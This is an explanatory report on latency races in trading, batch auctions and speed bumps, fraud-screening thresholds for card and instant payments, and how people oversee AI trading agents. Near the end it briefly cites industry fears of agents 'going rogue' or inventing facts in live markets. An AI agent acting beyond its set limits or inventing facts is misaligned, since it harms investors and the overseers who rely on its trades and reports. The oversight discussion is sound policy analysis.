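FIA EPTA (2020), which represents European trading firms, objected to an earlier version of the study. It argued that a race should count only if the owner of the quote tried to cancel. That would remove about 70% of the races and leave 20% to 30% of the profits. Aquilina and colleagues report a similar drop when they require a cancellation within the main window. When they allow 3 milliseconds, their results return to about 85% of the original, although some of those cancellations could be reactions to the race.

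The objection is weaker than it looks, because a slow market maker loses money on a stale quote whether or not it sends a cancellation that would arrive too late. The losses in races suggest that many of these quotes were stale. But some races probably had nothing to do with news. In about 12% of all races, the best price had just improved in a way that could have attracted the racers. For example, an investor's program might post an unusually high bid, and several firms might rush to sell to it. The investor loses money in that case too, even though the bid was never out of date.

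FIA EPTA also pointed out that the London Stock Exchange had changed its systems since 2015. If the model is right that faster equipment does not change the size of the prize, these changes affect the speed of the races more than their value.

Even $8.4 billion would be less than a quarter of the 2025 trading revenue of Jane Street, one of the largest firms, so sniping shares is unlikely to be the industry's main business.

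### What newer data add

No one seems to have published an equally complete count since. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* still relies on the London study for its direct evidence. More recent studies use more accurate clocks but usually lack data on failed messages.

Maciejewski found bursts of activity after trades in Nasdaq-100 futures that look like races, but left open why the orders arrive so close together. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) offers one way to tell whether traders are reacting to each other. In every share it examined, the gaps between changes to the order book cluster around 29 microseconds, roughly the time a message needs to go from the exchange to a trader's computer and back. A change that comes about that long after another could be a reaction to it, but if the gap is much shorter, both traders were probably responding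 to something earlier, because the second had no time to react to the first.

*Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, measured reactions to trades in Euro STOXX 50 futures at Eurex from January to August 2025. It divides fast traders into those with specialised chips, who often aim to react in less than a microsecond, and those with fast software, who aim for a few microseconds. A few microseconds would have been enough to win many of the London races in 2015, but a firm using software would now lose to any firm using a chip to compete for the same quote.

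Cryptocurrency exchanges are a partial counterexample to the constant prize. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked pairs of linked trades that exploit price differences. For one common type of pair on Binance, the most frequent delay between the two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Profits per pair fell over time, which the study tentatively attributes to growing competition. The results may differ from those for the S&P 500 pair because the price gaps have different causes. When news creates a gap, being faster doesn't change its size, but when a gap builds up until someone trades it away, faster traders catch it while it is still small.

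Stale prices also occur in dark pools, which are private venues that hide waiting orders. Many dark pools copy their prices from a public exchange, and if the copy is late, a fast trader can deal at the old price. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of dark-pool trades at stale prices. But the sums were small. Aquilina and colleagues quote an earlier estimate of about £4.2 million a year for British dark pools.

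According to Celent's *Déjà Queue*, the market maker Mosaic Finance claims that some rivals on the Eurex exchange use a technique that gets their orders in 3.2 nanoseconds early, and that this has diverted €75 million to €100 million a year from other traders since 2022. The technique supposedly requires three times the usual number of connections to the exchange, at €72,000 a year each. Eurex rejects the allegation, and the sum is Mosaic's own estimate. But a 3.2-nanosecond lead could plausibly decide races there, since the fastest firms' reaction times differ by only tens of nanoseconds.

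## Does the speed race help other investors, and would slower markets serve them better?

Trading programs have made it cheaper for other investors to trade, at least in the shares of large companies. But the race among those programs to be microseconds ahead of each other seems to raise costs slightly. Exchanges can weaken the race by holding short auctions or delaying some orders, and a few have tried.

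### Replacing the typists in New York

Until 2003, clerks published the best prices on the New York Stock Exchange by hand. They worked for each stock's specialist, the exchange's official market maker, and could barely keep up. If an electronic order changed the best price and nobody typed in the new one, a program published it after 30 seconds. Between January and May 2003, the exchange automated the whole job, starting with six stocks and adding the rest in stages.

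*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) compared stocks that had switched with stocks that were still waiting to switch. Electronic messages in the most active stocks rose by about half, a sign that programs were doing more. In the largest fifth of companies, the distance from the middle of the spread to either quote fell by 0.50 basis points, roughly a tenth of its average. The cost traders actually paid fell by 0.17 basis points, which is less than a tenth of a cent on a typical $46 share.

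Market makers lost much less to traders with newer information, probably because their programs could detect price changes and replace old quotes. Market makers did not pass all of the savings on to investors. Their net revenue per trade rose, perhaps because few firms had good programs yet, which kept competition weak. There was no clear effect on small companies' shares, but most of them switched at the end, which left few stocks to compare them with.

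Later research also suggests that fast programs help other investors. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) found that when very fast programs were more active, the order book held more shares and prices moved less over short periods. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, cite a test in which high-frequency traders cut back sharply after a change in exchange message fees, and spreads and small investors' trading costs rose.

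### More accurate prices, a few seconds early

Fast traders could also help by making prices more accurate. Brogaard and colleagues studied 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009, using Nasdaq data that identified the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. The researchers used a statistical model to split price movements into a lasting part and a part that soon reversed. The firms tended to trade in the direction of the lasting part and against the temporary part, even on the most volatile days. They did this by accepting other traders' offers, so those traders paid for some of the improvement.

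The firms' role may have changed since then. According to the abstract of a talk at Imperial College London, high-frequency traders account for 60% to 80% of price discovery, the process by which information gets into prices, and they contribute mainly through their own waiting orders.

But in the Nasdaq data, the firms' trades predicted prices less than three or four seconds ahead. A company deciding whether to build a factory gains little from a share price that is accurate three seconds sooner.

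Prices also need to reflect facts that someone had to dig up, and trading programs may make them reflect fewer of these facts. *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) examined how much information prices contained before scheduled company disclosures, using 54,879 combinations of a stock and a quarter. Prices contained 9% to 13% less information for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading.

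One possible reason is that research is less profitable when programs can detect the trades based on it. An investor who has spent weeks studying a company usually buys its shares gradually. If programs notice the buying and push up the price before the investor finishes, the investor makes less profit, and fewer people will do such research. Brogaard and colleagues cite evidence that high-frequency firms can anticipate other traders in this way. In similar Nasdaq data, the firms' purchases in one second predicted other traders' purchases afterwards.

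### Rain between Chicago and New York

None of these studies isolates the value of being faster than a rival. Researchers needed the fastest firms to lose their lead while everything else stayed the same, which happened whenever it rained hard on the route from Chicago to New York.

In 2011 and 2012, only a small group of firms could use the microwave networks between Chicago and New York. When heavy rain or snow disrupted the signals, these firms had to use the same cable as everyone else. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* that New York prices then took two milliseconds longer to react to Chicago futures, exactly the difference in transmission time between microwave and cable. Market makers' losses to better-informed traders (adverse selection) fell by up to 6.7%, and trading costs fell by up to 5.2%.

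Bad weather might also affect trading by making people gloomy, so in a 2016 draft Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the analysis using only rain in Ohio, which all the networks crossed but where few financial firms were based. The results held. Rain had no effect on trading costs in the Chicago futures market, which makes sense because nearly all the news travelled from Chicago to New York.

The firms' lead shrank permanently in the winter of 2012–13, when a microwave company began selling price updates from its network to anyone who paid a modest subscription. Competitors soon did the same. Afterwards, rain no longer affected trading costs in New York, costs were lower than before, and trading in the 100 funds studied increased. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the effect of rain, because it covers a single event and other things may have changed that winter.

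Harts, writing for the Modern Markets Initiative, an advocacy group for high-frequency trading, took the study as good news for the industry. He argued that the harm came when few firms had the technology and ended when it became widely available. That is a fair reading of the results, but wider access did not end the race between networks. And when several equally fast firms compete, the one with the stale quote still usually loses.

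Results from elsewhere help distinguish between kinds of speed. The figures for Japan and Sweden come from earlier research cited in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021).

| Change | Who became faster or slower | Effect on what traders paid |
|---|---|---|
| New York automates its quotes, 2003 | Everyone gets prices sooner | Down 0.17 basis points in the largest stocks |
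| A Japanese exchange upgrades its system | The exchange | Down 10% |
| A Swedish exchange offers better colocation | Market makers who buy it | Down 2.0% |
| Rain disrupts microwave links, 2011–12 | A few leading firms lose their advantage | Down by up to 5.2% |

Investors benefited when the whole market sped up, when market makers could react sooner, and when a few leading firms slowed down. The harm to investors therefore seems to come from a speed gap between the fastest firms and the owners of waiting offers.

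### People against faster programs

People who trade by hand may have a separate problem, because they cannot follow what fast programs are doing. In *Too Fast Too Furious*, Cartlidge and colleagues ran 20-minute sessions of a laboratory market with six students and six trading programs. The programs acted every 10 seconds in four sessions and every tenth of a second in three. The traders repeatedly received instructions to buy or sell, each with a private price limit, and earned the difference between that limit and the price at which they traded.

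The table shows average profit as a share of what traders would have earned if every trade had happened at the price where supply equals demand.

| | Slow programs | Fast programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| People | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| Whole market | 96.0% | 93.6% |

The programs gained almost nothing from being 100 times faster, and the difference was not statistically significant. The people did worse, and Cartlidge and colleagues suggest this was because fast offers came and went too quickly for people to take into account, or confused them.

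The experiment had only seven sessions, and the students had no trading experience and less than ten minutes of instruction. Cartlidge and colleagues expected efficiency to rise again if programs made around 90% of the trades. The experiment also provides little evidence about races between programs, because all the programs in a session ran at the same speed. Hanifan and colleagues cite later experiments in which the market partly split in two, as fast programs tended to trade with each other and slow traders did the same.

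### The stale quote in a batch auction

Budish and colleagues, whose model explains why sniping widens the spread, proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short time, then match them all at once at a single price. According to Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), economists generally suggest an interval from a fraction of a second to a few seconds.

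In the earlier example, Rival A made $40 by buying 1,000 shares worth $100.05 each at $100.01, because its order arrived 0.4 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation. If the exchange instead held an auction every 100 milliseconds, A's order would still arrive first, but it would have to wait for the auction. By then the market maker would have cancelled, so nobody would trade and the market maker would avoid the $40 loss.

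A's lead matters only if the auction falls between the two messages. If news is equally likely at any moment, the chance of that is 0.4 microseconds divided by 100 milliseconds, or 4 in a million. A market maker one millisecond slower than A would be too late only 1% of the time. Firms would therefore have much less reason to pay for tiny improvements in speed.

Suppose the market maker still fails to change its old offer before the auction. Rivals A and B both want 1,000 shares. If A bids $100.01, B can beat it with $100.02, and they have reason to keep raising their bids up to the shares' full value of $100.05. At that price they want 2,000 shares in total but only 1,000 are for sale, so the exchange sets the price at $100.05 and the market maker loses nothing. The rivals compete on price because arriving first no longer helps them. If only one rival noticed the news, though, it could still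 buy below full value.

The exchange also has to divide the 1,000 shares between A and B. If it divides them in proportion to order size, each has an incentive to ask for more than it wants, as Citadel Securities points out. Drawing lots among firms would avoid that, but a firm could then try to enter under several names.

### Delaying everyone, or only some orders

An exchange can also keep continuous trading and add a delay, often called a speed bump. The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending it through about 60 kilometres of coiled fibre. This delay alone would not help the market maker in the example, because A's order would still arrive first, after 350.0 microseconds, and the cancellation after 350.4.

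The delay works because IEX receives prices from other exchanges without the coil's delay and can adjust certain waiting orders automatically. For example, an investor can ask IEX to keep an order at the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask across all exchanges. When prices move elsewhere, IEX can update that order while a sniper's message is still travelling through the fibre. This doesn't protect an ordinary offer at $100.01, or even the adjustable order if the price moves on IEX first.

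The Canadian exchange Alpha protected ordinary waiting offers too. From 2015 it delayed orders that could trade immediately by one to three milliseconds, but did not delay orders that could only wait in the book, or their cancellations. In the example, A's order would spend at least 1,000 microseconds in the delay, and the cancellation would arrive after 0.4 microseconds. The market maker could be hundreds of microseconds slower than A and still cancel in time.

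The delay also lets a market maker cancel its offer before an ordinary investor's order arrives. Suppose a pension fund wants 2,000 shares and sees 1,000 offered on Alpha and 1,000 on another exchange. It sends both orders at the same time, and the other exchange fills its order at once. A market maker on Alpha sees that trade, guesses that a second order is coming, and cancels its offer before the order gets through the delay. The fund then has to pay more for the other half of its shares. It could send the Alpha order a little earlier, but the delay varied at random, so it couldn't make the two orders arrive exactly together.

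Whether investors lose overall depends on how often market makers use the delay in this way and how much they narrow their spreads in return for the protection. Researchers disagree about whether Alpha's delay raised costs across the Canadian market.

### Taiwan changes in the other direction

The best real-world test of batch auctions came when Taiwan stopped using them. Its stock exchange, about the fifteenth largest in the world, had held an auction every five seconds since 2014 and switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The timing was bad for both traders and researchers. A sell-off had just wiped out $340 billion of market value in two weeks, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

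Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar ones in South Korea to separate the effects of the switch from those of the pandemic. They used data from the three months up to January 2020 and the three months from May, leaving out the worst of the turmoil.

| Measure | Change in Taiwan relative to South Korea |
|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to better-informed traders | +36.4% |
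| The rest of what traders paid, which covers market makers' other costs and profit | −10.9% |
| Total that traders paid, relative to the middle of the spread | +5.1% |
| Quoted spread | +13.3% |
| Shares available at the best prices | −3.4% |

Budish and colleagues' theory predicts the result in the first row. The increase was largest in heavily traded stocks, where races are probably more common. In the less active stocks, the fall in other costs cancelled out the increase.

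The total is less certain. Measured from the levels before the switch, the first row is a rise of 1.7 basis points and the second a fall of 1.9, which together would leave traders slightly better off. Each estimate comes from its own regression, so they need not add up, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on the 5.1%. The raw averages, which aren't adjusted for the pandemic, do show an increase, from 22.4 to 23.5 basis points.

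Some measures of price accuracy improved and others got worse. This counts against the idea that accurate prices require continuous trading, at least when the alternative is an auction every five seconds.

Citadel Securities, which makes much of its money as a market maker in continuous markets, declared the same switch a clear success. It compared Taiwan with Hong Kong over the year before the switch and the year after. The number of shares on offer at the five best price levels more than doubled, from about 600,000 to 1.3 million. Trading value rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, which Citadel Securities describes as an additional 15%. The difference is 15 percentage points, so Taiwan's trading value was less than 9% higher than if it had grown at Hong Kong's rate.

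The two studies can both be right about the number of shares, because there may have been slightly fewer at the best price and many more behind it. But before the switch, the exchange published only the orders left over after each auction, so Citadel Securities' comparison leaves out the shares that had just traded.

They also disagree about costs. Indriawan and colleagues have the better measure because they calculated the spread from the orders left over after each auction. Citadel Securities inferred it from how much prices moved over two minutes, which depends on many other things. Even so, Citadel Securities' highest estimate of the saving is only 0.2 basis points.

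Taiwan had also shortened the interval between its stock auctions in steps before 2020. *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume* (2024) examines two of these changes. When the interval fell from 20 seconds to 15, the value traded in popular stocks rose by 10.57%. When it fell from 10 seconds to 5, individual investors' orders for large companies' shares became less likely to trade in the next auction.

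These results may not carry over to auctions that last a tenth of a second, or to other countries. Taiwan taxes share sales at 0.3%, or 0.15% for market makers, which makes many quick trades unprofitable. Most of its trading also takes place on one exchange, while American trading is spread across many.

### Selling the head start

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has auctioned a speed advantage to traders since April 2025. Its system, Timeboost, delays ordinary transactions by 200 milliseconds. In each auction, traders bid for the right to skip that delay for one minute, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

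In the earlier numerical example, one stale quote worth $40 appeared every minute. Under Timeboost, several firms that could exploit it would each bid close to $40 for that minute, and the winner would pay the network roughly that amount. A firm would have little reason to spend the money on faster equipment instead, because no equipment could make up for a 200-millisecond delay.

The owner of the stale quote still loses $40 unless it wins the auction. Investors would therefore pay the same spread as before, but the money would go to the network instead of to makers of chips and microwave towers, and the network could spend it on something useful. On Arbitrum, many people trade with pools of tokens that set prices by a formula and can't cancel a stale price.

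Anyone could bid for the speed advantage, but two bidders won most of the auctions in the first months. Firms that are good at finding stale prices can afford to bid more for the right to reach them first.

### Why most exchanges keep continuous trading

Citadel Securities objects to auctions mainly because traders can't know whether an order will succeed until the auction is over. This hardly matters to a person, since the average wait with 100-millisecond auctions would be 50 milliseconds, well below human reaction time. It matters more to a market maker that buys a fund in New Jersey and wants to sell futures in Chicago immediately to cover its risk. If only one of the two trades goes through, the firm has an unwanted position, and it may widen its spread to allow for that.

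The Taiwanese results give this objection some support. Market makers' other costs and profits fell by 10.9%, perhaps partly because they no longer had to wait five seconds to adjust their holdings. An auction held fifty times as often would presumably cause much less of this trouble and still leave market makers plenty of time to cancel orders. Trades aren't certain in continuous trading either, since every losing buy order in a race was aimed at an offer that seemed to be available.

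Competition between exchanges is a harder problem. If one exchange holds auctions while its rivals trade continuously, traders in a hurry can go elsewhere, and the auctions may attract too few orders to work well. Regulators could avoid this by making every exchange switch together, but they would be imposing a design on the whole market with little evidence of how short auctions perform. A trial on one exchange wouldn't settle how well they work. Indriawan and colleagues warn that different kinds of traders might move to that exchange and distort the comparison.

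Exchanges also have a financial reason to leave things as they are. They charge fees on trades, and races accounted for about a fifth of trading value in the London data. They sell colocation and fast data feeds, which would be worth less if microseconds stopped mattering. An exchange could replace some of this income by charging more for ordinary trades or by auctioning a head start, as Arbitrum does, but an auction would keep the cost to investors that the reform was meant to remove.

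By late 2021 only one American exchange operator, Cboe, had permission to hold periodic auctions for shares. It planned to run them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

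## Which financial decisions must a machine make without a person?

A person can control an action only if there is time to step in before it takes effect:

time to notice + time to understand + time to intervene < time before the action takes effect

A program has to decide alone when a person would take too long to decide before the action takes effect. An action has taken effect once undoing it is expensive or impossible. A share trade binds both sides as soon as the exchange matches it. A card payment is easier to undo because the bank can return the money later, though someone still bears the loss.

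The table applies this test to five decisions. The times for people are rough, and they assume that someone is already watching a screen.

| Decision | Time before it takes effect | Time a person needs | Can a person control each one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a stale quote | Often under a millisecond | At least 0.2 seconds | No |
| Approving a card payment | A second or two | Several minutes | No |
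| Screening an instant payment in the EU | 10 seconds | Several minutes | No |
| Executing a large order over a day | Hours for the plan, often under a second for each small order | Minutes | The plan, but not every small order |
| Changing an investment portfolio | Days or weeks | Hours or days | Yes |

A person cannot press a button fast enough to correct a stale quote. An investigator can notice a warning about a payment in a second, but understanding it takes longer because they have to look through the customer's past payments and perhaps phone the customer.

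The test identifies decisions that people can't make in time. It doesn't show that programs will make those decisions well, or that people should make all the others. A fund manager has days to approve a change to a portfolio, so a firm that lets a program make the change alone does so to save money or because it trusts the program to choose well.

### Deadlines set by rivals and deadlines set by services

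A market maker's deadline for cancelling a stale quote gets shorter as its rivals get faster. A firm can't lengthen this deadline by itself, but an exchange can by holding auctions. Even Taiwan's old five-second auctions, though, gave a person time to cancel only a few quotes, not to manage quotes in hundreds of stocks.

A law or a card network's rules set the deadline for a payment. The deadline is the same for every bank, and a bank gains little by answering early, so it can use the spare time for a more careful check. RegTech Analyst's *Stopping scams in seconds with real-time AML* reports that one digital bank's screening system took about 0.44 seconds on average to answer. Within a ten-second limit, that might leave enough time to run a quick language model. Lawmakers could also extend the limit, although customers would then wait longer.

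A large order has both kinds of deadline. The investor sets the end of the day as the deadline for the whole purchase, but each small order within it competes with other traders' orders for the best prices.

### When to refuse a card payment

When a customer taps a card, the bank's program compares the payment with the data it holds about the customer. PYMNTS's *Instant Payments Shift Fraud Liability Into Real Time* lists typical inputs for payment screening: the device, the number of payments in quick succession, the circumstances of the purchase, and the customer's usual behaviour. Retail Banker International also lists the amount, the time and the destination.

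The program combines these inputs into a score, which in the simplest case is the estimated probability of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, the bank refuses the payment. With a lower threshold, the bank stops more fraud but also refuses more payments from honest customers.

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs €200. Each wrongly refused customer costs €10 in lost fees, phone calls and goodwill. These invented figures show how the costs might change with the threshold:

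| Threshold | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed | Honest payments refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: approve everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | €20,000 |
| High | 40 | 60 | 50 | €12,500 |
| Medium | 70 | 30 | 300 | €9,000 |
| Low | 90 | 10 | 2,000 | €22,000 |

The medium threshold costs the least, although it refuses more than four honest payments for every fraud it stops. The low threshold stops the most fraud but costs more than having no screening at all, because there are so many honest payments that wrongly refusing even 2% of them is expensive.

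The bank can also work out the best threshold directly. If p is the probability of fraud, approving the payment costs €200 × p on average, and refusing it costs €10 × (1 − p). Refusing is cheaper when p is above 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. The bank should therefore refuse even a payment that is 95% likely to be honest.

The threshold also depends on the amount transferred and on who pays for fraud. The average fraudulent instant transfer in Europe is around €1,400, according to RegTech Analyst's *Rethinking SAR thresholds for APP scams in the instant era*. If refusing an honest transfer still costs €10, the best threshold falls to about 0.7%. But customers bore the vast majority of these losses, because they had technically authorised the payments, often after a scammer deceived them. A bank that pays only a tenth of each loss minimises its own costs with a threshold of about 6.7%, which lets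 through much more fraud. A law on refunds can therefore change what the program refuses, even if it gets no better at detecting fraud.

People still choose the threshold and investigate cases afterwards. At the medium threshold, the program refuses 370 payments. Examining each for five minutes would take about 31 hours, or one working day for roughly four people. The bank could afford to employ them, but customers wouldn't wait at the till while someone examined their payments.

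### Ten seconds for a bank transfer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks that offer ordinary transfers in euros to offer instant ones too, at any time. The money must reach the recipient within ten seconds, as Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024) explains. The payer must receive confirmation in the same time, and if none arrives, the payer's bank must restore the account. Payment providers outside the euro area must comply from January 2027, according to EUbusiness.

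With older transfers, banks had hours or days to examine a suspicious payment. Now a program has to approve or reject such a payment, and the bank cannot hold it for a person to review, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. An investigator can still look at a rejected payment afterwards, but by then the customer has had to make other arrangements.

To enforce sanctions, banks used to compare the payer and recipient of every transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. This flagged a very large number of transfers, most of which turned out to be harmless. Banks had no time to investigate flagged instant transfers, so they rejected them, including those of honest customers.

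EU lawmakers solved this by having banks do the check before the ten seconds begin. Banks now compare their own customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant transfer against them. A person can spend hours on a doubtful match without delaying a payment.

Two other checks happen in advance. Before a customer can authorise a transfer, the bank compares the recipient's name with the account number. If they almost match, the customer sees the name on the account and decides whether to continue. Customers can also set a maximum amount for instant transfers, per payment or per day.

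This approach works less well for fraud, because the payment itself may be the first sign of it. European Business Magazine reports that the European Banking Authority puts the risk of fraud up to ten times higher in instant transfers than in standard ones. The lack of human review may explain only part of the difference, since criminals also have reason to prefer payments that let them move the money on quickly.

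The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would require real-time monitoring of instant transfers and link refunds to monitoring failures, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. In the earlier example, a bank that had to pay more of the losses would lower its threshold. The regulation would also require the recipient's bank to freeze transactions it finds suspicious, according to William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed*.

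It is less clear whether the new rules would give people more time. Finologee, a software company, says the recipient's bank would have ten seconds to report that it had refused a transfer. *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era*, a summary by another company, Binar, says banks may delay or hold suspect instant transfers. If so, a program would still sort the payments within seconds, but an investigator could make the final decision on the suspicious ones.

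### Approving, watching and setting limits

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, so that person needs enough time for each action and enough attention for all of them. If an AI agent proposes 500 purchases a day and each takes a minute to review, reviewing them all takes more than eight hours. A hurried reviewer may approve things without thinking. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, warns in *AI in Trading* that a trader may come to rely on AI-written summaries without applying any judgement.

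A human on the loop watches the program act alone and can stop it. The person only has to react fast enough to stop a series of actions before the harm becomes serious. For example, someone watching a market-making program can't prevent its first bad trade, but might stop the program before it makes a thousand of them. This kind of oversight works best when a problem is easy to see and the losses build up slowly.

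People can also set limits in advance and have another program enforce them. Pre-trade checks work this way, and FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026) also mentions limits on a firm's positions. These controls are separate from the AI, so an error in the model can't loosen them. They don't depend on human reaction time, but people have to foresee what might go wrong. If a program sends the same bad order a thousand times, for example, a limit on the total position would stop it, but a maximum of 1,000 shares per order would not.

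Limits are especially useful when nobody can explain what a model did. FMSB notes that it may be impossible to trace an advanced model's output back to particular inputs. A person who has to understand a decision before approving it might then never be able to approve it. FMSB recommends paying more attention to results. People can check later whether a model predicted a price correctly without knowing why it made that prediction.

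The three arrangements can work together, and none of them removes human responsibility. FMSB recommends that every market-making AI agent have one named owner for its code and another for its use in the business.

### A slow planner and a fast executor

An AI agent that takes half a minute to reach a decision can still help with fast trading if it chooses the settings for a simpler program that places the orders.

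Suppose an investor wants to buy 100,000 shares during a trading day of six and a half hours. To avoid pushing up the price, a program buys in small orders, at an average of 256 shares a minute. The work could be split like this:

| Who or what | What it decides | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Person | To buy 100,000 shares for at most $50.50 each, and whether to stop early | Once, unless something changes |
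| AI agent | How fast to buy, between 150 and 400 shares a minute | Every 15 minutes, or after news |
| Fast program | The price, size and timing of each order | Many times a second |
| Pre-trade checks | Whether to let an order through | For every order |

Suppose a fast program is buying 100,000 shares at 256 a minute, and news arrives that makes it sensible to slow down to 150. If the AI agent that sets the rate takes 30 seconds to read the news and change the setting, the program buys 128 shares in that time instead of 75. The extra 53 shares are a small part of the order, but the same delay would make the agent useless for cancelling stale quotes.

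If the agent misreads the news and requests 40,000 shares a minute, the limits block the request. But they would allow a smaller mistake, such as requesting 400 shares a minute when 150 would be right. The fast program would then buy an extra 3,750 shares before the next scheduled change.

A person still decides the total, the highest price and the range of settings. If the agent made a change every 15 minutes, it would make about 26 decisions a day, few enough for a person to approve each one. The firm has to automate the small orders because of their speed, but it doesn't have to automate the agent's choices.

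EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). An algorithm that decides the size or timing of an order falls under the EU's rules even if a person sets the overall goal. Choosing only where to send an order doesn't count as algorithmic trading.

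FMSB describes a more cautious version of the design at a firm that continuously quotes currency prices. Language models turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into numerical signals. Other models combine these signals with market data to predict prices and estimate risks and how much a trade would move the market. Algorithms that learn by trial and error then adjust the firm's prices and decide how to trade, and separate checks test each order. The language models stay several steps away from the market because they are slow. They also have less authority than the agent in the example above because they only supply information.

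*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a survey by Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), describes a design that gives agents more control. One agent analyses the market, another trades, and a third coordinates them and settles conflicts. Human managers set only the overall objectives for the portfolio. An instruction to earn the highest return for a given level of risk leaves far more decisions to the agents than an instruction to buy 100,000 shares at no more than $50.50 each.

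### People in charge of trading robots

A person can also be the slow planner. In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024), Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues let people trade by hand in a laboratory market while also running simple programs called robots.

The experiment had 137 participants in 17 sessions, almost always eight at a time. They traded a stock that paid a random dividend, averaging $0.50 in experimental money, at the end of each of 15 periods. The stock was worthless after the last period, so it was worth $7.50 at the start and $0.50 less after each period. Participants knew how the dividends worked, but people in this kind of market usually still bid the price far above the stock's value, and then the price crashes.

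In 13 of the sessions, participants could launch robots. A maker robot kept an offer in the order book at a price the participant had chosen. A taker robot waited until someone else's offer reached the chosen price, then tried to accept it. In seven sessions, participants could stop their robots at any time. In three, a robot had to run until the end of the period. In the remaining three, participants also paid a penalty if they didn't launch a robot soon enough.

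Asparouhova and colleagues expected the robots to keep prices closer to the stock's value, because people would have to think about that value before choosing a robot's price. But the average gap between price and value was 179 cents without robots and between 161 and 209 cents in the three kinds of robot session, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Spreads were wider with robots for the first ten periods, and sudden price jumps and crashes were common at the start of the robot sessions. In one session, participants kept stopping and replacing robots, so they launched 35 in the first period although only five were running at any one time. Over all the periods, though, sudden price changes were significantly more common than in the manual sessions only when participants had to use robots. Crashes were less likely in trades that involved a manual order.

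Participants who used robots didn't earn more on average. Among people who sent similar numbers of orders, those who launched more robots earned more, but those who left a larger share of their trading to robots earned less. Participants who combined robots with manual trading got the best results. Skilled traders may be good at both choosing robots and trading by hand, so the study doesn't show that adding manual trading would raise anyone's earnings.

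The robots weren't racing each other, and they kept the prices people gave them instead of adapting. The participants were students with only brief training, so experienced planners might do better. But the early sessions show that the power to stop a program doesn't guarantee a calm market, because people used that power to change their minds, and the changes moved prices.

### What firms let AI agents do

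In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that finance may need more sophisticated ways to govern agents and hold people accountable. In November, traders said that agents that trade by themselves were "a long way off", citing the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

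These views are compatible, because Breeden was asking how to supervise agents once they are common, and the traders were predicting how soon they will be. Breeden also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The traders know the work well, but they have a stake in believing that agents won't replace them soon.

Breeden's statement is clearly right about decisions that must be made too quickly for a person to review, but less obviously right about slower ones, such as an AI agent's purchases for a consumer. Breeden noted that consumers have so far mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. They have time to do so, but approving every item would defeat the purpose of asking an agent to refill the fridge. The harder questions are how a customer can consent to a whole series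 of purchases and who pays if the agent makes a mistake.

The most detailed figures on how firms use AI come from a survey of 728 European financial firms in the third quarter of 2025, which the EU's markets regulator describes in ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). The firms reported 836 uses of AI, about half of them still in development or testing:

- 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading.
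- 20 were in managing portfolio risk and 19 in choosing portfolios.
- 17% involved AI agents, mostly for internal work.
- 5% had high autonomy, which ESMA calls "human out of the loop". Among the AI agents it was 10%, or about 14 systems.

The survey probably provides little information about the fastest traders. A third of the firms had ten employees or fewer, and only eight respondents were in the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest high-speed trading firms are based.

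Surveys and industry reports from 2026 also found that firms used AI widely but gave it little autonomy. In February and March, the consulting firm Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers and found that 55% used AI in at least one investment process, but few let it make decisions alone (InvestmentNews, *Most asset managers are using AI*). *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half the firms in another survey regularly used generative AI by late November, but autonomy was still limited.

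FMSB understood in February that firms did not use generative AI to trade directly. Its evidence came from its members, who have an interest in persuading regulators that existing rules are enough. A-Team Insight also reported that nobody was letting a language model place orders in a live, fast-moving market, because it might invent facts or behave unpredictably. WatersTechnology's *Adoption with caution* reported a consensus at one industry meeting that fully autonomous agents were "nowhere near production-ready".

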